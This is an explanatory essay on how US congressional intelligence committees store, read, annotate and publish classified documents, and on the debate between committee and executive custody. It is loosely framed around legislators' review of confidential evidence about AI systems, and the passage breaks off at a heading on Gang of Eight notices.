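# How members of the US Congress read classified intelligence in secure committee rooms, and which of the rules would suit evidence about AI systems

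## Compartmented material and who in Congress may read it

Congress oversees the US intelligence agencies mainly through the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, created in 1976, and the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, created in 1977. Both were created after revelations of widespread abuses by the agencies. The Senate committee's founding resolution, S. Res. 400, printed in the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, charged it with overseeing and studying the government's intelligence activities and proposing legislation about them. This work requires reading secret documents, most of which come from the executive branch. The committees keep many of these documents in their own guarded rooms, under rules on who may enter, what happens to readers' notes and whom readers may tell. These rules are now relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because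 legislators who want evidence about the safety of AI systems also have to read confidential records, many of them held by private companies.

### Levels, compartments and rooms

Apart from nuclear data, which has its own statute, the American classification system rests on a presidential order. *Executive Order 13526* (2009), the current one, issued by President Barack Obama, sets three levels. An official marks information Confidential if its unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage, and must choose the lower level if there is significant doubt about which applies. Only the president, the vice president and officials with written authority may make the original decision to classify. They may classify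 only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it, so a company's own test results do not become classifiable just because they are alarming.

Classification levels alone do not narrow the readership much. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, counted 1.19 million people with Top Secret clearances and actual access to classified information in October 2017. The agencies therefore add a parallel system of control for their most delicate material. POGO's *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances* defines sensitive compartmented information (SCI) as information about or derived from sensitive intelligence sources, methods or analytical processes. SCI is an extra condition on top of the ordinary classification level, not a fourth level. *Intelligence Community Directive 704* (2008), a rule from the Office of the Director of National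 Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, sets the eligibility standards for SCI. Officials write Top Secret clearance with SCI access as TS/SCI. Even people cleared for TS/SCI may read only the SCI that their work requires.

Special access programmes, which intelligence agencies usually call controlled access programmes, are tighter still. Under Obama's order, only a handful of senior officials may create one, unless the president authorises someone else. If no statute requires the programme, they must first find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal access criteria for its classification level would not protect it. The number of people with access must be "reasonably small".

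Under Intelligence Community Directive 705, ODNI's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), people may process, store, use or discuss SCI only in an accredited sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room or set of rooms that meets uniform physical and technical security requirements. The head of an intelligence agency, or an official acting for the head, accredits the SCIF before anyone uses it. An agency may waive the requirements for a given room if it documents a mission need, but the official who grants the waiver cannot also accredit the room.

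The directive applies to the intelligence agencies and the facilities they accredit, but the House has adopted the directive's standard too, according to *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026), a report by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. House offices may store Top Secret and special access material only in a room certified as a SCIF under Directive 705, so even a room that a House committee controls must meet a standard written by the executive branch. The Senate requires an approved container or vault for such material, and bars senators from storing it in their personal offices or discussing anything above Secret there.

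### Access by office and access by clearance

Under Obama's order, a person may have access to classified information only if an agency has found them eligible (what people ordinarily mean by a clearance), they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need-to-know. Congressional staff generally have to meet all three conditions. Members of Congress need no clearance because, according to the accepted view as POGO describes it, their access comes with their constitutional office. Requiring clearances for members would be a problem for oversight, since agencies could refuse them and so choose which elected members looked into their work.

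Some members have wanted to change this. Representative Steve Buyer proposed requiring members of two House committees to obtain clearances in order to serve, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Clearances Proposed for Some House Members*. He pointed to Randy "Duke" Cunningham, a member of both committees who had recently been convicted of accepting bribes. The requirement never became the general rule. In April 2026, Representative Fallon and Representative Crawford, who chairs the House intelligence committee, made a milder proposal. The House of Representatives' *H. Res. 1237* (2026) would require members who receive classified information to take a course in counterintelligence and the protection of secrets. Those who missed the deadline would lose access until they finished the course. Cleared staff already have to attend a security briefing before they read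 anything classified, and a refresher every year.

Members of Congress do not need security clearances, so their access depends mostly on need-to-know, and the two branches disagree about who judges it. Obama's order defines need-to-know as "a determination within the executive branch" that a person requires specific information for a lawful governmental function. Under congressional rules, according to POGO, the relevant congressional office decides.

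The House Intelligence Committee's *Rules of the Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence* for the 119th Congress (2025 to 2027) let every committee member see all the classified papers the committee receives, with two exceptions. A statute lets the president confine some notices of covert action to the "Gang of Eight", the party leaders of both chambers and the two senior members of each intelligence committee. The chair may also agree to a written request from the executive branch to restrict a document. Representatives outside the committee must apply in writing and explain why they need access. For committee staff, the chair applies a "strict" need-to-know test to special access and controlled access programmes.

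In practice, whoever holds a paper largely decides who may read it. A committee chair can rule on need-to-know for a paper in the committee's safe, but an agency that has kept the paper can decline to bring it. Much of the argument over custody is about who gets to judge need-to-know.

### How many aides

Members rely on staff to sort through the material and brief them, and both chambers limit how many aides may be cleared. According to the Congressional Research Service, a representative may have no more than two cleared aides in the personal office. An aide whom a representative shares with a committee counts as personal staff. Aides cannot get interim clearances, and the House does not process requests during a retiring member's last year. No personal aide to a representative may hold a clearance with access to SCI, so even an aide with a Top Secret clearance cannot help the representative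 understand a compartmented document.

A senator may also have two cleared aides, but with more room around the number:

- one fellow or detailee from the executive branch who holds a clearance with the home agency, and one cleared system administrator;
- one more cleared aide for senators on the committees on Armed Services, Foreign Relations, or Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, or on the Appropriations subcommittees for defence or for the State Department and foreign operations;
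- a waiver of the limits, if the majority or minority leader grants one.

These Senate figures come from a manual last revised in November 2020. Senators' personal aides could not get SCI access through their jobs either until November 2021. That month Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, announced that each senator could name one personal aide to apply for TS/SCI, as First Branch Forecast's *Senate Personal Offices Now Allowed a Staffer With TS/SCI Clearance* (2021) reported. The newsletter's publishers had lobbied for the change. The Hill's *Senators’ personal office staffers to get top security clearance* (2021) reported that this aide was in addition to the existing allocations, so a senator with no special committee seat could apparently have three cleared aides, one of them cleared for SCI. The Congressional Research Service's 2026 account does not mention the addition, so "two"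 is safer to read as the manual's figure than as a full count of what senators now have.

The change mattered because cleared staff had been scarce. POGO found that 637 Senate staff held active clearances in April 2019, 284 of them at the TS/SCI level, and that only 37 of the 100 senators had any staff able to read SCI. It found no public count for the House.

Committee staff can obtain SCI access, and the committee chair decides which positions need a clearance. POGO found no published cap on the number of cleared committee staff in the Senate. But these staff may not answer to the member who needs their help. Each senator on the intelligence committee has a designated aide with TS/SCI who is formally on the committee's staff but whom the senator hires and fires. The House committee has no such arrangement. Its chair appoints the majority's staff, and its senior minority member appoints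 the minority's. In 2021, First Branch Forecast reported that other members had asked for their own cleared aides without success.

### Oaths

Since the 104th Congress met in 1995, the House of Representatives has required a secrecy oath from every member, officer and employee. An older practice of swearing House officers to secrecy had lapsed by then. Members now take the oath once in each Congress, before they see anything classified. They swear not to disclose classified information received in the course of House service unless the House or its rules authorise it.

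Members and staff of the House intelligence committee swear a second oath. The committee added it to its rules in the 102nd Congress (1991 to 1993), after attempts to put it into law had failed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2011). It is worded much like the House oath, but it also covers causing a disclosure and names the committee, alongside the House, as able to authorise release. Committee staff must also sign a nondisclosure agreement.

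Senators take no secrecy oath, even when they join the intelligence committee. A 1993 attempt to impose one on both chambers failed. But Senate staff who receive a clearance sign a nondisclosure agreement, and the intelligence committee's staff must agree in writing and under oath to follow the Senate's rules.

This difference between the chambers matters less than it may seem, because members of both have a duty not to disclose intelligence without authority. Under S. Res. 400, the Senate's ethics committee can investigate a senator who discloses the intelligence committee's information without authority, and the House gives its own ethics committee a comparable power over representatives. An oath reminds members of the duty before they read.

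### Where the rules are written

The rules come from several sources. Federal law, chiefly the National Security Act of 1947 and its amendments, covers what the executive branch must report to the intelligence committees. Each chamber has its own rules and resolutions, such as S. Res. 400 and the House rule that contains the secrecy oath, and each intelligence committee also adopts its own rules. All of these are public. The House committee's rules are online, and the Senate committee's were printed in the Congressional Record at Senator Tom Cotton's request, as *U.S. Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Rules of Procedure* (2025).

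The security manuals are harder for outsiders to examine. Each chamber has a security office that processes clearances, sets storage standards and investigates suspected violations by staff. The Senate created its office in 1987 by a resolution that put it under the policy direction of the two party leaders. The resolution is printed in the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 106th Congress*. The House office, under the Sergeant at Arms, draws its authority from two 2003 letters that POGO could not find publicly, and its main web page is open only to congressional users. The Congressional Research Service quotes and summarises both offices' manuals, so outsiders can learn a good deal about them but cannot check the full text.

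The manuals also differ in how binding they are. The Senate's binds "all employees of the Senate", which does not include senators, as the Congressional Research Service noted in 2011. The House had no official manual at that time. Its current one, last revised in October 2017, has the stated purpose of establishing "recommendations" for safeguarding classified information.

The House intelligence committee also has its own security manual, which binds its members as well as its staff. Representatives from outside the committee must receive the applicable parts before they may read anything. The chair can change the manual at any time after consulting the senior minority member, whereas changing the committee's published rules takes a vote of the full committee and 48 hours' written notice. Some of the reading room's working details are therefore in the manual, which outsiders are also less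 able to check than the published rules.

There are three main positions on how Congress should read this material. Supporters of committee custody want the intelligence committees to keep the documents in their own SCIFs, under their own rules. Supporters of executive custody want the agencies to show legislators the documents but keep them, or take them back afterward. Supporters of access for every member argue that election to Congress qualifies any senator or representative to read a committee's documents, even without a seat on that committee.

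## The case for committee custody, and how reading works in the committees' rooms

Supporters of committee custody argue that a few members of Congress should read the intelligence agencies' most sensitive papers on behalf of the rest, in rooms their committee controls and from files their committee keeps. No agency will willingly give those papers to all 535 voting members, but if nobody in Congress reads them, nobody outside the executive branch checks what the agencies do.

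### Why a small committee with its own files

The Senate adopted this answer in S. Res. 400 on May 19, 1976. The House followed with H. Res. 658 on July 14, 1977, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence Adopts 119th Congress Rules* (2025), the committee was founded to oversee the whole intelligence community on behalf of the American people.

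In 1976 the Senate could not count on getting documents by demanding them, so its intelligence committee needed the agencies to come forward. S. Res. 400, as printed in the Senate's manual, let the committee issue subpoenas, but the committee could hardly subpoena documents about a programme it had never heard of. The resolution also declared it "the sense of the Senate" that agencies should keep the committee fully informed and give it any document it asked for, but this was only an opinion, and no agency had to obey it. Congress later put reporting duties into law, though agencies still have some choice about how much to put on paper and how soon to send it.

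The resolution gave them reasons to do so. All committee staff would need security clearances, at a level the committee set in consultation with the head of the intelligence community. The committee could let a personal representative of the president attend closed meetings. The president would have a chance to object before the committee published classified information that the executive branch wanted to keep secret. The resolution also put pressure on the agencies, because the new committee would write the bills authorising their spending. With narrow exceptions, the Senate undertook not to appropriate money for intelligence activities unless it had passed such a bill in the same or the preceding fiscal year.

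The resolution was also meant to make the committee one that other senators could rely on. It allows at most fifteen members. Eight come from the committees on Appropriations, Armed Services, Foreign Relations and the Judiciary, with one member of each party from each committee. The party leaders choose up to seven more from the Senate at large, with one more from the majority than from the minority. The majority party can therefore hold no more than eight of the fifteen seats, however large its majority in the Senate. The party leaders also sit on the committee without a vote. The minority leader picks the vice chair, who acts in the chair's place when the chair is absent. The U.S. House of Representatives was slightly looser about party balance. In the 104th Congress (1995 to 1997), its rule allowed up to sixteen members, with no more than nine from one party.

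A senator who never sees a given report can therefore expect that someone from the same party, and perhaps someone from the same committee, was able to read it. The select committee must report to the Senate at least quarterly and promptly raise anything that needs the Senate's attention. Under the resolution, other committees kept their authority to study intelligence activities that directly affect their own subjects, and their "full and prompt access" to the intelligence the agencies produce on those subjects.

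Even so, members outside the committees take much on trust. POPVOX's *Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence*, a page on a legislative tracking site, lists 24 hearings of the House committee and its subcommittees between March 2025 and April 2026. The committee closed 22 of them to the public, and the other two were the annual hearings on worldwide threats. Members outside the committees also have few ways to find out how diligently their colleagues inside read. Both committees must log what they show to outside members, but their published handling rules do not require them to record which papers their own members open.

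A small committee could exist without keeping any papers, since its members could read them at the agencies. The argument for custody is that a committee can learn more from papers it keeps. A member can compare last year's briefing paper with this year's and notice that an estimate or the legal justification for a programme has changed. Staff can spend months searching a file. The Senate committee's rules, printed in the Congressional Record, require it to have an audit staff able to examine the agencies' programmes, and auditing would be very hard if officials took their documents away after each briefing.

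Files also outlast the people who collected them. S. Res. 400, which created the committee, ordered the transfer to it of all the records of the Church Committee, the temporary Senate committee chaired by Senator Frank Church that had just investigated the agencies. The new committee could therefore see what the agencies had told the old one without having to ask them.

When a committee holds the record, an agency may have to ask the committee for access, which reverses the usual arrangement. Under the House Intelligence Committee's rules, an agency head who wants to review the transcript of a hearing where the agency testified must ask the chair in writing, and the chair may refuse. In the Senate, witnesses who want to check the transcript of their own testimony do so in the committee's office.

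One weakness of the case is that a committee that depends on the agencies' trust has a reason to avoid offending them, and its members may come to value being told things more than asking awkward questions. The committee's founders seem to have considered both dangers, since the same resolution that reassured the agencies also gave the committee a procedure for publishing their secrets over the president's objection. Whether the bargain works depends on how the committees run their secure rooms.

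### A document's path through the committee

The House and Senate intelligence committees each keep at least one US Capitol Police officer at the entrance to their offices at all times. In the House, visitors must identify themselves to the officer and to a member of the committee or its staff. In the Senate, they must show identification on request.

**Receipt.** House committee staff may accept the report on the committee's behalf. They work under a security director, who answers to the committee's staff director. The chair ultimately directs all staff on security matters, including the aides the minority appoints. In a dispute over how to handle a paper, the House minority would mostly have a right to be consulted. The Senate minority would have more authority, because the Senate committee's security director works under both the staff director and the minority staff director.

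If the agency sends the report only to the House committee, the committee receives it as executive session material. Members and staff may not disclose information that the committee received in executive session, "whether classified or not", unless the rules or the committee allow it. On that wording, declassifying the report later would not by itself free a member to talk about it.

The Senate's nearest equivalent is the label "committee sensitive". It covers information about the committee's confidential business if members discussed it in a closed session, if it contains the committee's own work product, or if the chair and vice chair designate it. Classified papers with this label must be handled under the full rules for classified material, while unclassified ones need only enough protection to prevent unauthorised disclosure.

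**Registration.** Staff then give the report a number. The Senate committee's staff director must keep a registry that numbers and identifies all classified papers the committee holds, and any committee member may consult it. The House registry also briefly describes each item's contents, and both members and staff of the committee may consult it. But it has to cover only classified information that came from the executive branch and "remain[s] in the possession of the Committee", so a report that an agency brought for a single reading and then took away would not need a lasting entry.

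The registry makes the right to read more useful in practice. A backbench member of the committee cannot ask for a report without knowing that it exists, and the chair's staff might not mention it, but the member can find it independently on the registry's numbered list. The Senate committee also requires staff to brief members early enough before a meeting for them to prepare, and a member can require the briefing to include a list of every relevant paper the committee has obtained.

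**Storage and reading.** The Senate committee must keep the report in an authorised security container inside its own SCIF. The House rules require "approved security storage locations", separate from other material, and say a reader must examine the report "in an appropriately secure manner", which they do not define. They leave the working details, such as where a member sits or what a member may carry in, to the House committee's security manual.

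**Copying and removal.** The Senate committee forbids copying the report or taking it out of the committee's offices unless committee business requires it and the rules provide for it. Anyone who takes the report out must return it to the committee's SCIF for overnight storage. A senator might carry it to a closed session elsewhere in the Capitol, but could not keep it in another safe overnight.

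The House rules are worded more strictly than the Senate's, with removal "strictly prohibited" except as the rules provide. But they let anyone remove classified information "in furtherance of official Committee business", under appropriate security procedures. Unlike the Senate rule, the House rule on handling classified papers sets no deadline for return and does not mention copying. The manual may cover both, so a representative who wants to know whether the report could stay out overnight would have to check it.

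**Archives.** Once the report is no longer in use, whatever the committee has kept of it may go to the National Archives with the committee's other records. The House's general rules determine when the public may see them. A chair who decides to withhold a record that would otherwise be available must tell the senior minority member, and any member of the committee can then take the question to the full committee.

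The two committees' rules therefore protect the papers in similar ways, but the Senate committee makes more of the detail public. It sets out its position on copying and overnight storage in a public rule, which it can amend only after giving every member 48 hours' written notice. The House committee leaves more of this to a document that outsiders cannot read. The Senate's approach is better for legislators who want to know their rights before they enter the room.

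### Who inside the committee may read

A senator on the committee has access "at all times" to all papers and other material that the committee has received from any source. The Senate rule lists no exceptions, whereas the House rule has two, for covert action notices and for executive requests. The difference is smaller in practice, because the statute on covert action notices applies to both chambers and the Senate rule gives no access to papers the committee never received.

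Access also includes time to read before voting. Members of the Senate committee must have a reasonable opportunity to examine all relevant material before the committee decides what to do with any testimony or papers it has received. The House committee guarantees its members the same opportunity only before it decides whether to bring a matter to the attention of the full House.

Staff have no such general right. In the Senate, an aide needs an appropriate clearance and a need-to-know to see any classified information, not only material from the most restricted programmes. The committee determines need-to-know through its staff director and minority staff director. Unlike other aides, the committee's minority staff director and minority counsel have access under the rules to everything in its files. Aides whom senators choose as their designated representatives have the same access as other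 committee staff, as determined by the chair and vice chair.

The House's rules are different. Committee staff must hold the appropriate clearance before they read anything classified, but the chair's strict need-to-know test applies only to special access programmes and similarly restricted material. The chair decides, consulting the senior minority member when applicable, and the staff director carries out the decision. An aide could thus read most of the file on an agency's surveillance programmes but be refused the compartment that explains how one of them works. A chair who disliked an inquiry could also slow it by limiting the number of cleared readers. The consultation requirement makes this harder to do quietly, but it does not give the minority a veto.

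Both committees count consultants as staff, so an outside specialist can read classified papers for either committee if they get the necessary clearance and accept the same secrecy obligations as an employee. This matters for small committees, whose members cannot be experts in all of satellites, codebreaking and surveillance law.

### What happens to notes

Neither committee's published rules contain a general ban on notes by its own members, though people often describe the committees' rooms as places where members may read but not write. The rules control where some notes go and who may see or hear what is in them.

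The Senate rule covers notes taken at closed meetings by anyone present, including senators, staff and visitors. The committee's security director "may require", but does not have to, that the notes go back to the secure storage area in the committee's offices when the meeting ends. The committee may later make the notes available to the department, office or committee concerned, but only under its own security procedures.

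That rule does not mention notes that a senator makes alone while reading a document, but other rules cover them. Under President Obama's order on classification, anyone who extracts or summarises classified information must carry its classification over to the new document. If a senator copies out a paragraph of a Top Secret report, the copy is also Top Secret and must go into the committee's safe overnight like the original. A note with nothing classified in it could still be committee sensitive if it records what members discussed in a closed session.

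In the House, the main provision is Rule 15(D). It covers any person's notes of material that the committee's members and staff may not disclose, including information from executive sessions and the substance of closed hearings and briefings. Such notes "shall remain Committee material", and nobody may discuss or disclose them publicly unless the committee authorises it. Rule 15(D) does not specify where a committee member must keep the notes, but the general ban on removing classified information covers classified notes. A separate rule normally requires that notes taken by readers from outside the committee be stored with the committee.

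The House committee's security manual may add further limits, such as restricting notebooks, requiring staff to number pages or forbidding notes on particular programmes. It would therefore be too strong to say without qualification that House committee members may take notes. The published rules establish that any notes a member does take belong to the committee's files, not to the member.

This arrangement lets members do more than read. They can write down a question, leave the page in the safe and return to it months later when an official gives a different answer. The arrangement is less helpful to members who want to consult a personal aide, work from home or check a technical point with someone who has no clearance. They have to rely on the committee's own staff instead.

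### How a committee makes secrets public

Custody would matter less if the executive branch could always stop a committee from publishing what it held. Committees can usually avoid that dispute by writing a separate unclassified report. On November 17, 2026, for example, the House Intelligence Committee approved the release of an unclassified report on "anomalous health incidents", the unexplained illnesses that American officials have reported at home and abroad. House committee rules require a majority vote for an investigative report, and members normally get three days to read the draft before they vote.

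The harder case is a document that the executive branch has classified and wants to keep secret. Section 8 of S. Res. 400 sets out what the Senate committee must do:

1. Any member of the committee may ask for a vote on disclosure, and the committee must meet to vote within five days. To publish, it must determine that disclosure would serve the public interest.
2. If the vote favours disclosure, the committee notifies the Senate's majority and minority leaders, and consults them before it notifies the president.
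3. The committee then waits five days. It may publish after that, unless the president personally objects in writing, gives reasons, and certifies that the threat to the national interest is grave enough to outweigh any public interest in disclosure.
4. If the president objects, the two leaders acting together, or the committee by majority vote, may refer the question to the full Senate. When the committee votes to do so, its chair must report the matter no later than the Senate's next day in session.
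5. The Senate takes it up in closed session on the fourth day of session after the report, or earlier if the leaders agree, and has until about the ninth day to finish.
6. Senators then vote in open session, without debate and without revealing the information. They can approve disclosure of all or part of it, refuse, or send it back to the committee, which then makes the final decision.

The president's objection therefore moves the decision to the Senate but does not settle it. Because the president must object personally and give reasons, an agency cannot block publication by itself. The procedure still favours secrecy in one respect, because after an objection the resolution neither requires a referral nor sets a deadline for one. A committee majority that becomes unwilling to press for publication can keep the document secret by making no referral.

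The House procedure, in clause 11(g) of House Rule X, follows the same pattern. A member can force a committee vote within five days. If the committee votes to publish classified material that the executive branch wants to keep secret, it notifies the president, who has five days to object personally and in writing on the same grounds. The committee can then refer the question to the House by majority vote, with a recommendation. The House debates it in closed session and votes in open session. If the House rejects the recommendation, it sends the question back to the committee for a new recommendation.

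The chambers differ on who makes the final decision to publish. If the president objects, the House committee cannot publish without the House's permission, but the Senate can return the final decision to its committee. The Senate also involves its party leaders before the president learns of the committee's vote, which the House's clause 11(g) does not require.

Neither procedure allows a member to publish alone. A senator on the committee who thinks a document should be public can demand a vote, but has to keep it secret if the committee votes no. This limit is part of the committee's bargain with the agencies, which send papers to its fifteen senators on the understanding that releasing them takes a majority.

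### The House committee's meeting of March 24, 2026

The House Intelligence Committee applied several of these rules at a closed meeting one evening in March 2026. According to POPVOX, the agenda was to amend the committee's rules and release committee transcripts, and the meeting was in HVC-304, the committee's secure suite in the Capitol. POPVOX lists the meeting under March 19, but the committee dates it to March 24. The legislative news service Legis1 reported in *House Intelligence Committee Votes to Unseal 2019 Atkinson Transcripts* that the committee adopted the amendment and held three recorded votes.

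The committee's statement about the meeting covers the transcripts but omits the amendment, so it is unclear which rule changed. The Congressional Record's *Publication of Committee Rules* (2025) contains the text that the committee adopted by voice vote on February 7, 2025. That text remains the best public guide to the House rules, though at least one provision has since changed. The committee's rules require the chair to post record votes online within two business days, with an unclassified description of what members voted on. If the amendment went to a record vote, the chair had to post at least a description of it.

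The transcripts came from two hearings in 2019 with Michael Atkinson, then the inspector general of the intelligence community. They concerned his handling of the whistleblower complaint that led to President Donald Trump's first impeachment. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) announced that it would send one transcript to ODNI for a classification review and then publish it with the other, which was unclassified. The committee's chairman, Rick Crawford, complained that the intelligence agencies too often hide "behind the veil of overclassification". The declassified transcripts came back on the evening of April 10, and the committee published them on April 13, twenty days after the vote (House Intelligence Committee, *Chairman Crawford Releases Transcripts from 2019 Hearings with Former ICIG Michael Atkinson*, 2026).

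The episode is evidence for the value of a committee keeping its own files. The committee had held the hearings more than six years earlier, under a different majority, and still had the transcripts to publish. If an agency had held the only record, the committee would have had to ask for it. The episode did not test clause 11(g), because ODNI cooperated, and Crawford thanked its director, Tulsi Gabbard, for moving quickly. The material was also the committee's own record of testimony, which is much easier to release than an agency's report on its sources.

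At the same meeting, the committee voted to give the Justice Department classified transcripts connected with John Brennan, who directed the CIA from 2013 to 2017. The vote followed party lines, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ inquiry into John Brennan intensifies after House sends classified transcripts* (2026). Democrats objected that they had received the material only days earlier and had too little time to review it. The department had asked for the records, CNN's Rabinowitz reported in *Federal prosecutors to get classified House documents in Brennan probe*, and the committee would not make them public. Prosecutors were investigating allegations that Brennan had lied to Congress about an intelligence assessment of Russian meddling in the 2016 election. He has repeatedly denied wrongdoing.

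The February 2025 rules allowed such a transfer. They bar members and staff from discussing the committee's work in connection with any legal proceeding unless the committee directs it, so the committee had to act before anyone could hand over the transcripts. The Democrats' complaint about time had less support in the rules. The House rules guarantee a reasonable opportunity to examine material when the proposal is to inform the full House, but this proposal was to inform prosecutors. The Senate committee's broader rule would have let members insist on time to read before the vote.

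The transfer also complicates the argument from trust. Prosecutors have good reasons to see testimony that may have been false, and the House rules already let the chair share transcripts with an agency's inspector general for that purpose. But the committee's files contain what witnesses and agencies told it in confidence, and a bare majority of a later committee can decide to send them elsewhere. An agency deciding how much to put in writing for the committee therefore has to consider who might control those files in six years.

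## The case for executive custody, and how limited briefings and read-and-return work

Supporters of executive custody want the executive branch to keep secret papers, so that no later committee majority can decide where they go. An official would either describe a paper to a few legislators or let them read it and then take it back. Supporters argue that the Constitution puts the president in charge of national security secrets. Their second argument, which doesn't depend on the first, is that a secret is safer when fewer people hold a copy.

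### The president's constitutional claim

The fullest statement of the constitutional claim is *Access to Classified Information* (1996), by the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that gives the executive branch legal advice. The CIA had asked it about Richard Nuccio, a State Department official who might lose his access to SCI after disclosing classified information to a member of Congress.

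The office took no view on Nuccio himself. It replied that the president must have "ultimate and unimpeded authority" over the collection, retention and dissemination of national security information in the executive branch, with no exception for Congress. It derived this authority from the president's roles as commander in chief, head of the executive branch and the country's representative abroad. It concluded that a law giving lower-ranking officials a right to show secrets to legislators would be unconstitutional, because someone answerable to the president has to make that decision. In the office's view, even members of Congress had to have a need to know, which each agency would judge through its usual channels.

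The claim's main support in the courts is *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision. The Court wrote that the president's authority to control access to national security information comes primarily from the Constitution and "exists quite apart from any explicit congressional grant". But the case was about whether a federal personnel board could review a decision on a Navy employee's security clearance. The Department of Justice's *Whistleblower Protections for Classified Disclosures* (1998) relies on the passage but describes the question in the case as one of statute. Congress was not asking for any documents, so the Court did not have to decide whether the president could withhold them.

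The department was testifying to the House intelligence committee about two whistleblower bills. The Senate's bill would have required the president to tell employees that they could give Congress classified evidence of misconduct. The department called it unconstitutional because employees would decide how and when Congress learned secrets. The department accepted the House's bill, which sent complaints through an inspector general and the head of the agency. The agency head could withhold a complaint in exceptional cases but would have to explain why to the intelligence committees. The department was willing to let Congress see evidence of misconduct, as long as someone in the executive branch could stop a particular disclosure.

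The department also gave a history of presidents withholding papers. In 1792 the House asked for documents about General Arthur St. Clair's failed 1791 expedition. George Washington's cabinet agreed unanimously that he should withhold any that would harm the public if disclosed. In 1794 Washington withheld parts of diplomatic correspondence with France that the Senate had requested. In 1796 James Madison, then a member of the House, conceded that a president could withhold information of a kind that could not be disclosed at the time.

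These are good precedents for withholding a particular paper, at least for a while, but weaker support for "unimpeded" authority. Washington's cabinet concluded that he could safely release all the St. Clair papers, and he did so once the House narrowed its request. The department itself described such refusals as very rare.

Later administrations largely kept to this position. In 2007 the Department of Justice cited *Egan* in opposing a bill much like the Senate's 1998 bill. The Office of Legal Counsel softened its view slightly in June 2011, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *OLC Opinion Notes Role for Congress in Classification*. Its acting head, Caroline Krass, wrote that the president's authority did not mean that Congress "entirely lacks authority to legislate" on disclosing classified information. In September 2019 the office concluded that the Director of National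 Intelligence could withhold from Congress the whistleblower complaint that led to President Trump's first impeachment. According to Coogle's *Interfering with the Watchman* (2020), that opinion relied on the office's own reading of the whistleblower statutes and purported to override the inspector general's determination.

### Sources and copies

John Jay made an early case for protecting sources in the *Federalist Papers*, the essays of 1787 and 1788 that urged ratification of the Constitution. He wrote that some people with useful intelligence would trust the president to keep it secret, but not the Senate, and still less a large assembly. If he was right, wide readership can do harm even when nobody leaks, because a foreign official who expects forty legislators to read a report of what he says may decide not to talk.

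Removing names can help protect sources. In December 1790 Thomas Jefferson, then secretary of state, sent the House a report on Mediterranean trade that included a confidential European source's advice about buying peace with Algiers but withheld the source's name. The Justice Department stated in 1998 that the executive branch still removed details that would identify confidential sources when it gave Congress secret information. If removing these details makes a paper safe, the agency has less reason to take it back. This does not work for a report whose contents alone reveal the source, such as an account of a conversation between two people.

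Part of the case for limiting copies is that more readers mean more chances of a leak. If, for illustration, each reader independently has a 1 per cent chance of letting a secret out, the chance that at least one does so is about 8 per cent with eight readers (1 − 0.99⁸) and about 33 per cent with forty. A paper kept in a committee's file is also exposed for years to new staff, theft and votes to release it, while one that an official takes back after an hour is not. The administration relied on similar reasoning when it cut back its sharing with Congress after a leak in 2025.

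The same reasoning applies to officials. Christopher Fox, the inspector general of the intelligence community, investigates misconduct across the agencies. In *Statement for the Record*, Fox (2026) told the House committee about a draft classified memorandum. ODNI had shared the draft with another agency's leaders after a citizen brought allegations to ODNI in October 2025. It spread to at least three other government entities, and its contents then reached the press. Fox mentioned no legislator in that chain. If hundreds of officials can open a report, an agency gains little by limiting it to eight members of Congress, so the limit is easier to defend when the executive branch keeps its own list of readers equally short.

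### Congress's reply and the text of the law

Senators of both parties rejected the constitutional claim in February 1998, at the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's hearings on *Disclosure of Classified Information to Congress* (1998). The Senate had voted 98 to 1 the year before for a provision like the one the Justice Department opposed. Richard Shelby, the committee's Republican chairman, argued that the president's constitutional authority over classified information is not exclusive, and that Congress had legislated extensively on the subject. Carl Levin, a Democrat, complained that the 1996 opinion cited neither the Constitution's text nor case law for its central claim.

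Louis Fisher, a separation-of-powers specialist at the Congressional Research Service, argued that the president's title of commander in chief makes sense only alongside the military powers that the Constitution gives Congress, which include declaring war, raising armies and making rules for the armed forces. He added that the intelligence committees already had procedures to protect secrets. Shelby and his colleague Pat Roberts also made the practical argument that employees who can lawfully take evidence of misconduct to a committee have less reason to take it to a reporter.

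In a 1989 case about nondisclosure agreements, the Supreme Court left the dispute unsettled and told the trial court not to rule on the two branches' relative authority unless that was imperative. The trial court then dismissed the case on other grounds. In practice, statutes and bargaining set most of the limits on each branch.

The main statute is the National Security Act, whose *General congressional oversight provisions* (2015) are in section 3091 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code. The president must keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant planned ones, and must ensure that they are told promptly of any illegal activity. The president does not need the committees' approval to start an activity. Under section 3091(e), nobody may treat the Act as authority to withhold information from the committees on the ground that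 telling them would be an unauthorised disclosure.

Section 3092 of the U.S. Code, *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions*, requires the agencies to keep the committees informed and to give them any material they request for their work, including the legal basis for an activity. The duty applies only to the extent consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods, or "other exceptionally sensitive matters", from unauthorised disclosure. Section 3093 applies the same qualification to reporting on covert action.

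Under section 3091(e) the committees are proper readers of any secret, but the "due regard" wording lets an agency hesitate to share one. James Clapper, President Obama's Director of National Intelligence, thought the wording gave him some latitude over how to tell the committees but not over whether to tell them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *“Gang of Four” Congressional Intelligence Notifications* (2013). Congress went further when it explained similar wording in 1980, accepting that in "extremely rare circumstances" agencies might not share certain sensitive aspects of an operation.

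The exception is narrow on either reading. But section 3091(e) limits only what people may read into the Act, so it does not apply to a president who claims a constitutional power to withhold information.

Read-and-return is possible because none of the three sections specifies who keeps the documents. To "furnish" material ordinarily means to hand it over, but the law does not expressly entitle the committees to keep it or the agencies to take it back.

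### Gang of Eight notice

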